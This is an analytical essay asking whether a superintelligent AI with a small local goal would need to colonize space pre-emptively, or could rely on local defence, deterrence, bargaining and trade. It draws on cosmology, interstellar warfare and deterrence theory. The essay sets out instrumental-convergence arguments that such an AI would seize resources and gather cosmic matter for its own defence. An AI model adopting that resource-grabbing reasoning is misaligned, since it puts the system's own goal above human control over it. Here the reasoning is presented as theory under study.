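# Deterrence, bargaining and trade at first contact as alternatives to pre-emptive cosmic expansion

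## Why might an AI with a small, local goal want distant territory?

Pre-emptive expansion means claiming stars and galaxies before meeting any rival, so that no rival can emerge there or take them first. Several writers on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) have argued that even a system whose goals concern one small place would have reason to expand this way. Human states that fear their neighbours can instead fortify, threaten retaliation, negotiate borders and trade. Whether these options could also protect a superintelligence, and with fewer resources than expansion, is a theoretical question. Nobody has met an alien civilization or built an AI that can cross interstellar space, so the arguments draw on physics, game theory and the study of war between people.

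Very different goals can lead to the same behaviour. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this instrumental convergence. He argued that some intermediate aims, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, would help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares later modelled the idea formally.

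Goals differ, though, in where an agent can advance them. An agent can advance a distributed goal anywhere. For example, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can use a galaxy a billion light years away just as well as a nearby one, even if news of the paperclips never gets home. A local goal depends only on what happens in one place, such as keeping one structure in one star system intact. A distant galaxy can help or harm a local goal only if something travels from the galaxy to that place.

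Bostrom argues that an AI that cared only about the volume of space around its home planet would still have reason to expand, because outside resources could help it indirectly. It could use them to build computers that work out better uses for that volume, and to build ever stronger defences around it. Each additional resource would help much less than the last, but the AI would also need to use much less to acquire it. Once an AI has von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from whatever they find, colonizing a large part of the universe takes about the same resources as building and launching one probe that works. An AI that discounts the future would still have this reason to expand. It would give little weight today to the gains from a probe launched 100 million years from now, but it would discount the resources needed to launch it by the same factor.

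*Can the AI be satisfied*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same case with the example of a car. An AI whose only aim was to paint one particular car red could still use extra energy to check the colour and build defences so that nobody ever painted it blue. On this argument, an AI with a single thing to guard until the end of time will prefer to gather the universe's matter into defences against aliens who might arrive millions of years later.

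Both versions show that more resources would be worth something to such an AI, but neither compares expansion with other ways of being safe. Bostrom also draws the conclusion for a singleton, his term for an agent with no serious rivals. He warns that strategic considerations which nobody yet fully understands complicate matters for an AI that cannot rule rivals out. This is a large exception because, natural hazards aside, ever-thicker walls are useful only to an agent that expects an enemy.

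### The argument from competing intelligences

*Convergent instrumental strategies*, on the reference site Arbital, outlines what almost any goal would give an AI reason to do. One branch concerns the "reachable cosmos". Most matter and energy is far away, so the AI sends out self-replicating probes, with error correction so that the copies keep its goal. If the goal is distributed, the probes should hurry to distant galaxies before the expansion of the universe puts them out of reach. If the goal is local, the probes should go where they can still send matter and energy home in time.

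The AI should also spread quickly to forestall competing intelligences, even if it does not want the resources for their own sake. A competitor might capture matter and defend it before the AI could use it, or might grow into a danger to whatever the AI values. According to Arbital, if the AI's goals are local, that danger matters only in galaxies that are round-trip-reachable, meaning close enough that something sent there or arising there could still reach the AI's starting point despite cosmic expansion.

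For an AI that only wants an existing structure to last, the two reasons are largely the same. The structure itself needs little matter, and the AI would use a captured galaxy mostly for defense, so losing the galaxy to a competitor matters mainly if the competitor is dangerous. The argument therefore depends on the threat, which Arbital acknowledges might be absent. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that so many stars show no sign of intelligent life. If its solution implied that there is no competition, forestalling competitors would no longer be a reason to hurry. The outline does not estimate how likely a dangerous competitor is, or what it would take to deal with one by other means.

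### How far away a threat can start

The round-trip condition comes from the accelerating expansion of the space between groups of galaxies. Light that leaves home today will never reach the most distant galaxies. Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) puts the limit for a one-way journey at 16.5 billion light years in today's distances, a range that contains about 20 billion galaxies. The limit for a round trip is half that distance, and a sphere of half the radius has an eighth of the volume, which leaves around 2 billion galaxies. Heyl's *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* (2013) gives the same limits in terms of redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light, which increases with distance. The limit is a redshift of 1.7 for a one-way trip and 0.65 for a round trip. The galaxy 3C 324 lies between the two limits, and in the worked example of *Twin Paradox in de Sitter Spacetime*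 (2010), a traveller can reach it but cannot return home.

Real probes travel slower than light. The physicist S. Jay Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the one-way limit as a budget, which he sets at 16.6 billion light years. A probe that covers a distance R at a fraction v of light speed uses up R/v of the budget, because that is how far light could have gone in the meantime. A signal home at light speed uses up another R. The farthest colony that can still get word back therefore satisfies

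R/v + R = 16.6, or R = 16.6 v/(1 + v).

For probes close to light speed, R, the greatest distance from which a signal could return home, is 8.3 billion light years, and seven-eighths of the volume they could settle lies beyond it. At half light speed, R is about 5.5 billion light years, with about 70% of the settled volume beyond it. A ship returning at half light speed could come back from only about 4.2 billion light years. Olson applies the result to Bostrom's AI. For a goal confined to the home galaxy, expanding beyond R brings no benefit, so presumably the expansion stops there. This assumes that the colonies keep the original goal for billions of years. If each colony finds its own reasons to settle the next galaxy, the expansion continues.

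The round-trip limit applies to threats too, even though an attacker needs to make only one trip. A rival 12 billion light years away could launch something today that would eventually arrive, but going there would not prevent it. Even at nearly light speed, the AI's probes would use up 12 of the 16.5 billion light years on the way out, and the remaining 4.5 billion would be too little for anything still in that galaxy to reach the AI's home. Anything from there that could do harm must have left before the probes arrived, so the place to stop it is nearer home.

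The danger from distant rivals may also be temporary. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years, nothing outside the Local Group (the Milky Way and the 54 other galaxies that gravity binds to it) will be able to reach the group. After that, an AI guarding one place "until the end of time" would have to fear only what was already inside the group. This assumes that the universe's expansion keeps accelerating as the standard cosmological model predicts. Ord notes that current measurements fit the model but do not settle the matter. If the acceleration stopped, there might be no such limit, and a rival at any distance could eventually become a threat.

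### A and B

Two hypothetical parties make the question more concrete. A is a superintelligence with the local goal of preserving one structure in one star system. B is a civilization, or the AI that has succeeded one, that is expanding through space and may eventually encounter A. Contact is the first time the two can observe, signal to or reach each other. If A assigns a specific probability to contact, whatever its value, it has roughly these choices.

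- Expand first, and hold so much territory that B never arises nearby or meets A's forces far from the structure.
- Defend locally, by fortifying the one star system and leaving the rest of the sky alone.
- Threaten retaliation. This is deterrence: keeping an opponent from attacking by making it expect to lose more than it would gain.
- Agree a border. This takes bargaining, in which the parties settle who gets what, and each compares the offer with what it expects if there is no deal.
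- Trade, giving B something it values in return for leaving the structure in peace.

A can combine expansion with deterrence, bargaining and trade, and expansion may strengthen the other three. With a thousand galaxies, A can retaliate harder and offer more than it could with one star, though holding that much territory has drawbacks of its own. A's small goal both helps and hurts its bargaining position. B would give up almost nothing by leaving one star system alone, but if that system is all A has, A can give B little reason to do so.

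### Expanding civilizations that meet

The most developed picture of what B might be like comes from the economist Robin Hanson. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) try to explain why humanity looks strangely early. If life has to pass through several very unlikely steps to reach humanity's level, most advanced life should appear late, on planets of long-lived stars. They suggest that some civilizations, which they call "grabby", expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they hold and prevent others from arising there. These civilizations would soon fill the universe, so a civilization that finds itself in empty space has to be an early one.

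The model has three adjustable numbers: how often grabby civilizations arise, how steeply that rate climbs with time, and how fast they spread. After fitting these to Earth's history and the empty-looking sky, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume. Each would eventually hold about 100,000 to 30 million galaxies, and humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, rounds this to about a billion years.

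Those dates assume that both sides are expanding. In the model's time units, a civilization that stays at home waits twice as long for the other's frontier to arrive. A could therefore delay the meeting by staying put, but the meeting would then happen at A's home.

The estimates, compared with the round-trip limit, suggest that Arbital's condition offers little comfort to A. Two frontiers that meet within 2 billion years meet within 2 billion light years of home, far inside the 8 billion or so from which a fast traveller could return. Thirty million galaxies is also a small fraction of the 2 billion that such a traveller could reach and return from. If Hanson and colleagues are even roughly right, A's expansion would end at somebody else's border long before it reached the cosmic horizon.

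The model leaves open what happens at the border. Civilizations that meet "might fight over volumes, or maintain peaceful borders". In the simulations, each one stops and keeps what it has, but Hanson and colleagues adopt that rule only to have something concrete to draw, so it is not evidence of peace. The estimates assume that humanity's date is a typical sample of when such civilizations begin, and that astronomers would have noticed an occupied region. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes the second assumption. If machines expand without large visible works, an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that nobody is coming. Hanson and colleagues grant that they could then no longer infer from the sky how fast the frontiers move. B might be slower than they suppose, and already visible but unrecognized.

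### Why A has to choose before contact

Waiting to see B before deciding what to do is a poor plan for A because of light lag, the delay that the speed of light imposes on seeing, signalling and striking. Suppose B starts a billion light years away and spreads at 90% of light speed. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, the first light from B takes a billion years to reach A, and by then B's frontier has covered nine-tenths of the distance. The frontier arrives about 110 million years later. At 99% of light speed, A gets only about 10 million years of warning. Ord points out that B could shorten this further by delaying visible activity in each galaxy until its light could no longer give the expansion away, so that A would not see B until it arrived. The same effect helps Hanson and colleagues explain the empty sky, because a civilisation with a fast frontier has already taken most of the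 places from which it could be seen.

Ten million years is still a long time to fortify one star system, so A could perhaps leave some decisions about local defence until the warning. But it couldn't wait that long to decide about territory, because by the time A sees B, nearly everything between them belongs to B, and A's power to retaliate or make offers depends on what it has already gathered.

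The expansion of the universe alone would not force A to hurry. According to Ord, a year's delay puts about one part in five billion of the affectable galaxies out of reach, and a billion-year delay about 20%. A's case for moving early depends on B, a rival that could take far more than that in the same time.

Hanson's blog post describes a civilization that makes the opposite choice. Its rulers ban colonization because they cannot govern distant colonies, and Hanson expects this to put them at a "great disadvantage" if they meet a civilization that did expand. He thinks they might ban it anyway, because a danger perhaps a billion years away would matter little to them compared with present worries. A has less reason to dismiss such a distant danger, because its whole aim is for the structure to last. Hanson does not estimate the size of the disadvantage, which depends on how many resources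 it would take to overrun a small defender that has had a billion years to prepare.

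## How hard is it to conquer a prepared defender in space?

*Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, by the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), gives the most detailed answer so far. It considers a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light years apart. Millidge assumes that each galaxy belongs to a single civilization that commands most of the energy of its stars and has no technology left to invent. The two civilizations are about equally strong, and nothing travels faster than light. Millidge, who warns that he is not a physicist, concludes that such a war would be defence-dominant, meaning that the attacker would have to use much more matter and energy than the defender to gain anything. He reaches this conclusion by examining three weapons that could cross between the galaxies.

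### Lasers

A Dyson sphere is a swarm of collectors that catches most of a star's light. A civilization with one around every star could use them to power lasers and aim many of the lasers at one spot in another galaxy. Intergalactic space is so empty that it would absorb almost none of the light. Millidge estimates that the beams would deliver about 10^35 watts, the output of some 260 million Suns, to an area a few hundred kilometres in radius. The defender would get no warning, because nothing can outrun the light. The same equipment would carry power between stars in peacetime, so building it would not reveal a plan to attack.

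Light lag makes it hard to hit a distant target that can change course. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there, so the target has 5 million years in which to move. An advanced civilization could predict the orbits of stars and planets that far ahead, but a free-flying habitat with an engine can change course. If it changes its speed by one metre per second, it ends up about 1,000 astronomical units (1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun) from where the attacker expects it, ignoring gravity. Searching a circle of that radius once, with a spot of 100 km radius and a thousand shots a second, the fastest rate that Millidge mentions, would take about 80 million years.

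The attacker could instead widen the beam to cover the whole area. Millidge expects this to reduce the beam's effect to "a moderate warming", but that depends on how far the habitat could have strayed. Spread over a circle 1,000 AU in radius, 10^35 watts would still be more than 900 times as bright as sunlight on Earth. A habitat that changes its speed by 30 metres per second is much safer. It could be anywhere within half a light year, and a beam wide enough to cover that area would be about as bright as sunlight on Earth.

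Millidge's prepared defender therefore treats anything in orbit around a star as expendable. It draws the hydrogen out of its stars to fuel billions of habitats, each of which changes course at random every few thousand years. Attacking it would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". The 2025 paper *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* also finds that an unpredictable course protects a vessel, but describes a danger in going too fast. On a ship heading for Earth so close to light speed that its clocks ran ten thousand times slow, human history from hunter-gatherers to interstellar probes would seem to take less than a year. A defender moving that fast would have little time to respond to a new rival.

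Scattering has drawbacks. Mobile habitats use energy less efficiently than Dyson spheres, and a mind spread over a large volume thinks slowly because its parts have to wait for each other's signals. The defender also can't stay compact and scatter only when it sees a laser attack, because it gets no warning before the beam arrives.

### Correcting the laser's numbers

Millidge writes that the beam could vaporize the Earth in 10 microseconds. Pulling the Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 10^32 joules, which the beam, at 10^35 watts, would deliver in about a millisecond. Rob Wiblin, who presented the analysis in a 2026 video for 80,000 Hours, correctly gives the ratio of energy to power as a thousandth but still arrives at "a few microseconds". A defender could not react within a millisecond either.

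The size of the laser matters more. Every beam spreads, and a wider source spreads less. The radius r of the central spot at a distance L is

r = 1.22 λL/D,

where λ is the wavelength and D is the width of the laser's aperture, the opening or array that the light leaves from. *A Roadmap to Interstellar Flight* (2016), a plan for pushing small probes with lasers, includes the same factor of 1.22 for a circular array. With a wavelength of one micrometre and a distance of 2.5 million light years (2.4 × 10^22 metres), a spot of 100 km radius requires an aperture of about 2.9 × 10^11 metres, or 2 AU. Millidge has apertures "thousands of kilometers across", which would light up a spot millions of kilometres in radius.

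The same limit applies to the laser signals that astronomers look for from other civilizations. *Four years of wide-field search for nanosecond optical transients* (2024) gives the example of a laser one kilometre wide and 10,000 light years away, which would make a spot about 50 million km in radius at Earth. At the distance of Andromeda, which is 250 times as far, the spot would be 250 times as wide. *The Local Galactic Transient Survey Applied to an Optical Search* (2025) estimates spots of about 10 AU under its own assumptions, and stresses how precisely the sender would have to aim.

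An aperture of 2 AU is as wide as the Earth's orbit, but so is a Dyson sphere built at the Earth's distance from the Sun, and Millidge's civilizations would have millions of those. They would also have telescopes 100 AU wide to pick out one-kilometre details in Andromeda. A telescope is easier to build at that size than a transmitter, because it can consist of small mirrors scattered far apart. A scattered transmitter sends most of its light outside the central spot, so the weapon would have to be nearly solid. A shorter wavelength would reduce the required aperture in proportion.

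The correction makes small targets harder to hit, which helps the defender a little, but it does not protect large targets on predictable orbits. The Earth would catch only about a millionth of the beam from a laser 5,000 km wide, and would still absorb 10^32 joules in about a quarter of an hour. An anonymous online critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, argues that Millidge's biggest mistake is his treatment of beam spreading. Its aperture figure of 100 to 1,000 AU is far too high for a 100 km spot, but it too concludes that the defender probably has the advantage. The critique also rejects Millidge's suggestion of sheltering behind a black hole, because the hole's gravity would bend the light and focus it on the far side.

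### Relativistic projectiles

A relativistic projectile does its damage through kinetic energy alone. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with Aliens*, calculates that 1,000 kg moving at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 gigatons of TNT, about half the yield of all the world's nuclear weapons. At 99% of light speed it carries 131 gigatons. Launching a projectile takes at least as much energy as it carries, and the attacker loses the mass, so projectiles are less efficient than lasers, but they can steer. Millidge imagines a projectile that surveys the enemy galaxy during the last ten to a hundred thousand years of its flight, selects a target and corrects its course until it hits, so a habitat could no longer stay safe by moving at random.

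But a projectile is slower than light, so the defender can see it coming. If the defender notices it at a distance d, and it moves at speed v, the warning is the projectile's travel time minus the light's:

warning = d/v − d/c.

A projectile from Andromeda travelling at 90% of light speed would give a defender at most about 280,000 years of warning. If the defender first notices it 20 AU away, the warning is about 18 minutes, or less than two at 99% of light speed. For a probe at 12% of light speed, Korhonen's rough estimate is 12 to 24 hours, if the defender has sensors as good as the Hubble Space Telescope's and the probe makes no effort to hide.

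How early the defender notices the attack is therefore crucial, and Millidge admits that the outcome is not certain. The attacker can keep its projectiles cold and dark and radiate their heat away from the target. The defender can station sensors hundreds of thousands of light years out and spread clouds of dust along the likely approaches. Dust is already a concern for physicists who design interstellar probes. *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (2016) finds that collisions with dust grains would melt and crater a fast craft's surface. According to *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (2015), such a craft also scatters the faint microwave radiation that fills space. This might reveal the craft, though the paper does not establish from how far away.

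Once the defender has seen a projectile, it can deflect it instead of stopping it. Space is so empty that a small push sideways will usually make the projectile miss everything. Lasers can boil material off one side, which blinds the sensors and provides the push, and their aim improves as the projectile gets closer. The anonymous critique objects that the push takes a lot of energy, and estimates 10^20 joules to give a projectile of a million tonnes a sideways speed of 25 metres per second. Even if that is right, the same projectile at 90% of light speed carries about 10^26 joules, so the attacker has spent about a million times as much energy as the defender.

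The attacker can respond by launching more projectiles. Millidge thinks a galaxy could launch trillions at once, some as small as golf balls, and time them to arrive together. Accelerating a trillion one-tonne projectiles to 90% of light speed would take three and a half days of the Sun's output, if no energy were wasted. A laser defence that handled a thousand a second, which is within the range Millidge suggests for a defence based on a Dyson sphere, would need over 30 years to deal with them all. Deflecting them would take very little energy, so the defender is more likely to run out of time than energy. It would need many more lasers and would have to detect the wave from far enough away. Energy use is therefore a poor measure of which side is winning.

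### Invasion ships

An attacker that wants to hold territory has to send something that stops when it arrives. Nobody at the destination will help it brake, so a rocket must carry its own braking fuel, which the attacker also has to accelerate. A ship whose exhaust leaves at a tenth of light speed would need about 2.5 million tonnes at the start of braking for every tonne that comes to rest from 90% of light speed, or about 240 tonnes from half light speed. A magnetic sail, which brakes by dragging against the thin gas between the stars, needs no braking fuel but gets hot and glows.

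Any method of braking makes the ships conspicuous. The exhaust points at the defender, and Millidge expects the burn to last for thousands of years. The surviving ships then face an enemy with its whole industry nearby, and their own supplies are millions of years away. Millidge therefore uses invaders only late in the war. In his plan, projectiles leave long before the lasers fire, so that both arrive at the same moment. The bombardment continues for millions of years, and for most of that time the attacker doesn't know what effect it is having, because news of the first hit takes 2.5 million years to get back. The attacker sends small self-replicating probes only when the defences are failing. The probes hide in the wreckage, multiply and build lasers inside the enemy's galaxy, where light lag is much shorter.

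This helps A defend its single star system. B normally expands by sending settlers, who have to stop at every star they colonize, and visitors that stop are the easiest to see and shoot.

### When the defender's advantage fails

A young or careless civilization is the first exception. If most of what it owns is on planets and around stars, a surprise attack could ruin it with little effort. Humanity is in this position today. Wiblin still thinks an attack on Earth in the next 1,000 years is unlikely, because none has come in the past billion years. He expects that by then people could have placed backups of civilization in random orbits around the Sun. However well A defended itself later, it would first have to get through the same exposed period.

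The second exception is an attacker that wants destruction for its own sake. Millidge's argument is mainly economic. An AI that wants paperclips would have fewer if it invaded the next galaxy, because the war would use more resources than the conquest brought in. An attacker that hates its neighbour would accept that loss and could keep up a siege indefinitely. Wiblin adds that if such an attacker has a specific aim, like making the other civilization stop doing something, it could probably achieve it with fewer resources through negotiation or trade.

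The third factor is distance. Light lag and beam spread both grow in proportion to it, so the defender's protection shrinks as the attacker gets closer.

| Distance to the attacker | Age of the attacker's information when its beam lands | How far a habitat strays after a change of 1 m/s | Laser width for a spot of 100 km radius | Longest warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
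| 10 light years | 20 years | 630,000 km | 1,200 km | 1.1 years |
| 100,000 light years | 200,000 years | 42 AU | 12 million km | 11,000 years |
| 2.5 million light years | 5 million years | 1,050 AU | 2 AU | 280,000 years |

At 10 light years, a laser of the size Millidge gives for intergalactic war would be big enough. A beam powered by a single Sun-like star could cover every place a habitat might have reached after changing its velocity by 30 metres per second, and would be 250 times as bright as sunlight. Millidge accepts that attack and defence are "much more finely balanced" between neighbouring stars, or in a galaxy that two factions share. He still gives the defender a small advantage there, but doesn't estimate its size.

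### The case for the attacker

Gwern Branwen's essay *Colder Wars* comes to the opposite conclusion. Branwen compares war in space to the early Cold War, when some Americans wanted to strike the Soviet Union before it had many nuclear weapons. Striking first is tempting if attacks can come from every side at once, each is devastating, the defender cannot stop them, and the defender sees them too late to respond. Branwen argues that war in space meets all four conditions even better than nuclear war does.

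In the essay's main scenario, the weapon is a comet or an asteroid. An attacker could slip into the outer reaches of the victim's own planetary system, where Branwen puts the number of bodies more than 100 km across at about 70,000, and send some of them inward. It could also launch a body at a large fraction of light speed from another star, blacken it with soot and fit small motors to correct its course. Blowing up a billion tonnes of ice on its way to New York would leave a billion tonnes of ice on its way to New York. (Branwen also doubts that the victim could tell who was responsible, which matters more for retaliation than for defence.)

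Energy limits how large a projectile an attacker can use. Accelerating Halley's comet to half the speed of light would take two or three hours of the Sun's entire output, which a civilization that controls a star could easily supply. Accelerating Neptune's moon Triton, another of Branwen's examples, to the same speed would take about 25,000 years of that output. Branwen concedes that accelerating a moon might take so much energy that the target would notice in time.

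The falling ice is unstoppable only if the defender detects it late. Pieces of a comet broken up minutes before impact still hit, but with a year's warning they drift apart and most miss, and pushing the comet aside is also easy. Branwen recognises much of this and lists the defender's advantages: longer-ranged lasers, armour hundreds of metres thick and oceans to absorb waste heat. An asteroid could also carry lasers and armour, and it only has to last until it hits. Branwen calls the balance unclear, but then assumes it favours the attacker. The essay makes a good case for watching the sky from far away and accurately describes the danger to a planet with poor sensors, but it does not show that a defender with a deep network of sensors would lose.

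Military writers also disagree about whether attack or defence has the advantage in satellite warfare. *In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz 2025, in the journal *Space and Defense*) argues that attack is the stronger form of war in space. On Earth, a defender normally fights near its supplies, hides its forces and prepares strong positions. Kleitz argues that space is too transparent and too remote for any of this to help, so the best defence is an immediate counterattack. Townsend (2020) expects large constellations of satellites to shift the advantage towards the defence. An article in The Space Review also argues for defence, drawing on Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist whose views Kleitz thinks do not apply to space.

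These authors are writing about states on one planet, whose satellites are a fraction of a light second apart. Space is much less transparent over interstellar distances, because everything an attacker sees is years or millennia out of date. A defender at its home star also has its industry nearby, unlike Kleitz's defender. The argument applies better to A's distant outposts, which would be as far from A's industry as from B's, and where an immediate counterattack would be impossible.

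No one has tested any of this. In a July 2025 talk published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he is surprised by how often people tell him they are confident that space warfare is defence-dominant. If they are wrong, he points out, a small share of one's resources will not be enough for defence. Everyone would have to build up weapons, and an opponent that valued growth and conquest for their own sake would not want to end the arms race. Millidge's reasoning about projectiles and invasion ships deserves some confidence because it follows from distance and the energy needed for high speed, but his conclusion about lasers depends on the defender having somewhere to move.

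### One system instead of a galaxy

Millidge's defender survives because it can lose many of its billions of habitats and many of the spare factories it keeps cold and dark on obscure orbits. A can spread out its lasers, sensors and computers like this, but not the structure, which a single hit could destroy. Korhonen similarly argues that an attacker can hardly ever be sure of killing every survivor, which is reassuring for a species but doesn't protect the structure.

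The defender in Millidge's war is also as strong as the attacker. If pushing a projectile aside takes a millionth of the energy needed to launch it, A's one star could hold off projectiles launched with the energy of about a million stars, provided that A saw them in time. An attacker with a large galaxy would have over a hundred billion stars. A would also need sensors far from home. To get a year's warning, they would have to be 9 light years away for a projectile at 90% of light speed, and 99 light years away for one at 99%. The number of sensors increases with the square of the distance, because they have to cover every direction. The territory needed is still very small compared with a galaxy. A small structure is also easier to protect than a planet, because a smaller push makes the projectile miss.

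Lasers are the greater danger. Millidge says that shielding could protect something vital that cannot move, but that the resources needed would be "immense", including several solar masses of material to boil away and a cooling system several AU across. A's whole system contains about one solar mass, nearly all of it in the star. Even a solar mass of shielding might not last long. The beam that disperses the Earth in a millisecond would get through that much similar material, about 333,000 Earths, in five or six minutes. This reverses the usual relation between attack and defence for an object that stays where it is, since the attacker could destroy a star's mass of shielding with a few minutes of power.

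A could let the structure wander within its system, if the goal allowed that. How much room it would need depends on how much B owns. Sunlight at the Earth's distance covers a sphere one AU in radius, which has the same area as a flat circle 2 AU in radius. An attacker with the output of N Suns can therefore light a circle of radius

R = 2√N AU

as brightly as the Sun lights the Earth, and any smaller circle more brightly. Against a single star, the structure would be fairly safe if it moved unpredictably around the inner system. Against the 260 million Suns in Millidge's example, it would need to roam over a region 32,000 AU in radius, about a thousand times the distance from the Sun to Neptune.

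At intergalactic range, A could also move its star. Millidge remarks that this takes a lot of resources, but A would have millions of years to do it. A giant mirror that reflected back half the light of a Sun-like star would push the star very gently. Over 5 million years, this would carry the whole system roughly 0.4 light years off its predicted course, in a direction that an attacker in Andromeda could not have known when it fired. If the attacker widened a beam of 10^35 watts to cover everywhere the system might be, the beam would be only slightly brighter than sunlight. The mirror would be useless against an attacker 10 light years away, because it would shift the system by only about 60 km in 20 years.

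So A's chances depend on how close B can get. From millions of light years away, even a very large B would struggle to hit a structure whose star kept changing course. Once B has settled the surrounding stars, it can hardly miss, and a fast frontier would reach those stars not long after its own light. A might be able to shoot down B's settlers as they slowed, at least for some distance around its home, and every light year it kept empty would make the structure harder to hit. A would then be defending a zone beyond its own system, but that zone could not grow very large while A drew on the energy of one star. If B did settle nearby, A could not physically stop a determined attack on the structure and would have to make sure that B did not want to fire.

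## Can the threat of retaliation protect a local goal?

Deterrence requires that some of A's forces survive B's attack and can identify the attacker. B must know of the threat beforehand and believe that A, or whatever is left of A, would carry it out. A must also be able to reach something that B values.

A simple inequality combines them. Let V be what B would gain from the attack, D the damage that A's retaliation would do, and s the chance that A's forces survive, find the right target and carry out the strike. If B weighs its gain against its expected loss, the threat deters it when

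V < s × D.

Suppose B would gain one star system, so V = 1, and s = 0.1. A must then be able to destroy more than ten systems' worth of what B values. An s of 0.1 is not especially pessimistic, since it results from a 50% chance that the forces survive, a 50% chance that they identify B and a 40% chance that they carry out the strike.

A's modest goal helps, because it keeps V small. Energy would not be an obstacle to retaliation either, since a few days of a Sun-like star's output could send 100 billion one-tonne projectiles at each of ten systems. But B can defend its systems in the same way as A, with far more material. If defence is strong in space, A is harder to attack, but its threat of retaliation is also weaker.

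The astrobiologist Charles Cockell thinks colonies within the solar system might keep the peace because they are so fragile (*What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare*, Nautilus, 2016). A large enough hole in one dome could kill thousands of people, so each colony could easily hurt the others. But A and B are not equally fragile, because A could damage only a small part of B.

### Why a first strike is a gamble

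Korhonen considers a civilization that detects humanity and thinks about destroying it before it becomes dangerous. The early Cold War case for striking the Soviet Union first rested on the same calculation. In 1954 a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke a war before the Soviet Union had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the continental United States. The argument was that if war has some chance of breaking out, it will come eventually, and will be worse the later it comes. War is bound to come eventually only if its yearly chance does not shrink towards zero. The United States never carried out such a plan, partly for moral and political reasons and partly because the Soviet Union, which had the bomb from 1949, would almost certainly have hit back, and losing even one city would have been a disaster. Missile submarines later made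 it nearly impossible to destroy all of an opponent's weapons at once.

An interstellar attacker would have even less reason to be confident. If the galaxy held a million evenly spaced civilizations, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart, and an attack at nearly light speed would arrive at least 400 years after the events that prompted it. With 100,000 civilizations, the delay would be almost 900 years. By then the victim might have built habitats far from its star, sent out colony ships or overtaken the attacker's technology. It might also have been more advanced from the start than it looked. Korhonen suggests that an old civilization could imitate the signals of a young one to lure out aggressors.

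Even a few survivors could eventually retaliate. Korhonen calculates that a population of 5,000 growing by 1% a year would reach seven billion in little more than 700 years. The correct figure is about 1,400 years, but that is still a short time for an attacker that wanted lasting safety.

To escape punishment, the attacker has to identify all the important targets, hit them hard enough and permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate. There must also be no third civilization that responds. Korhonen multiplies the chances of these four conditions:

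P(punished) = 1 − P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no third party).

The attacker's chance of being punished is 0.185 if it is 95% sure of each, and 0.34 if it is 90% sure.

These figures are too high to use as s, because a victim whose weapons survive must still work out who attacked, decide to retaliate and get through the attacker's defences. If the chance of doing all that were one in four, 0.185 would fall to about 0.046, and A would have to be able to destroy about 22 systems to protect one.

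Korhonen bases an estimate of how much damage is enough on a study of American and Russian nuclear forces that treated the ability to destroy any ten cities as an adequate deterrent. The ten largest American cities hold 24.5 million people, or 7.9% of the population, so Korhonen concludes that a defender must threaten 1% to 10% of everything the attacker has. By that measure, A could not deter a B with 100 billion systems, because it would have to threaten at least a billion of them. By the inequality above, A might need to threaten only ten. The inequality is the better guide if B is an AI that values every system equally, since such an AI would weigh its gains against its losses regardless of how much else it owned.

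B may also have a different motive from Korhonen's attacker, which is probably confined to one planetary system and attacks because it fears that another civilization might someday destroy it. According to Korhonen, a civilization that has mastered interstellar travel could get materials more safely elsewhere and would gain no security by killing neighbours that could not harm it. Korhonen doubts that civilizations which strip every system they reach exist in our galaxy, because nobody has seen any sign of one. But B could be such a civilization from another galaxy, and it would want A's star for its matter.

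### When weapons look like a threat

Interstellar distance removes one danger of the Cold War, the need to keep weapons ready for immediate use. Nuclear missiles can arrive within half an hour, so both sides kept large forces on alert, with a constant risk of accident or sabotage. Korhonen points out that interstellar flights last decades or centuries, so taking a few more years to prepare the response makes little difference. A could therefore keep its weapons unarmed, or even in pieces.

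But B may see the weapons as preparation for an attack. Any fast starship could serve as a relativistic projectile, and Korhonen warns that a vulnerable civilization might feel threatened by the mere ability to build one. A probe could also hit an inhabited world by accident and provoke a counter-attack.

B therefore has to consider f, the chance that A's weapons will hit it even if it leaves A alone. Attacking A costs B an expected s × D, but holding back costs it f × D. The condition for deterrence becomes

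V < (s − f) × D.

With V = 1, s = 0.1 and f = 0.05, A must be able to destroy more than 20 systems instead of 10. If f equals s, no arsenal is large enough. If f is greater than s, a larger arsenal gives B more reason to attack. Pre-emptive expansion has the same drawback on a larger scale, since it means sending fast ships in every direction.

### Identifying the attacker

Unlike Korhonen, Branwen argues in *Colder Wars* that deterrence will fail in space because attackers can remain anonymous. On Earth, satellites track a missile from its launch. If someone smuggles a bomb into a harbour, the mix of isotopes in the fallout shows which country made the material. If an interstellar attacker used one of the victim's own comets, as in Branwen's main scenario, the debris would show only that the comet was local. The attacker could also throw a body stolen from a third civilization's system,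 and the victim might then retaliate against the wrong party.

A has less to worry about if there is only one suspect. An expanding B is probably visible, and if A has seen no other civilization within reach, it can blame B for any attack. A also has some chance of catching the culprits, because ships sent to tamper with objects in its outer system have to brake on the way in.

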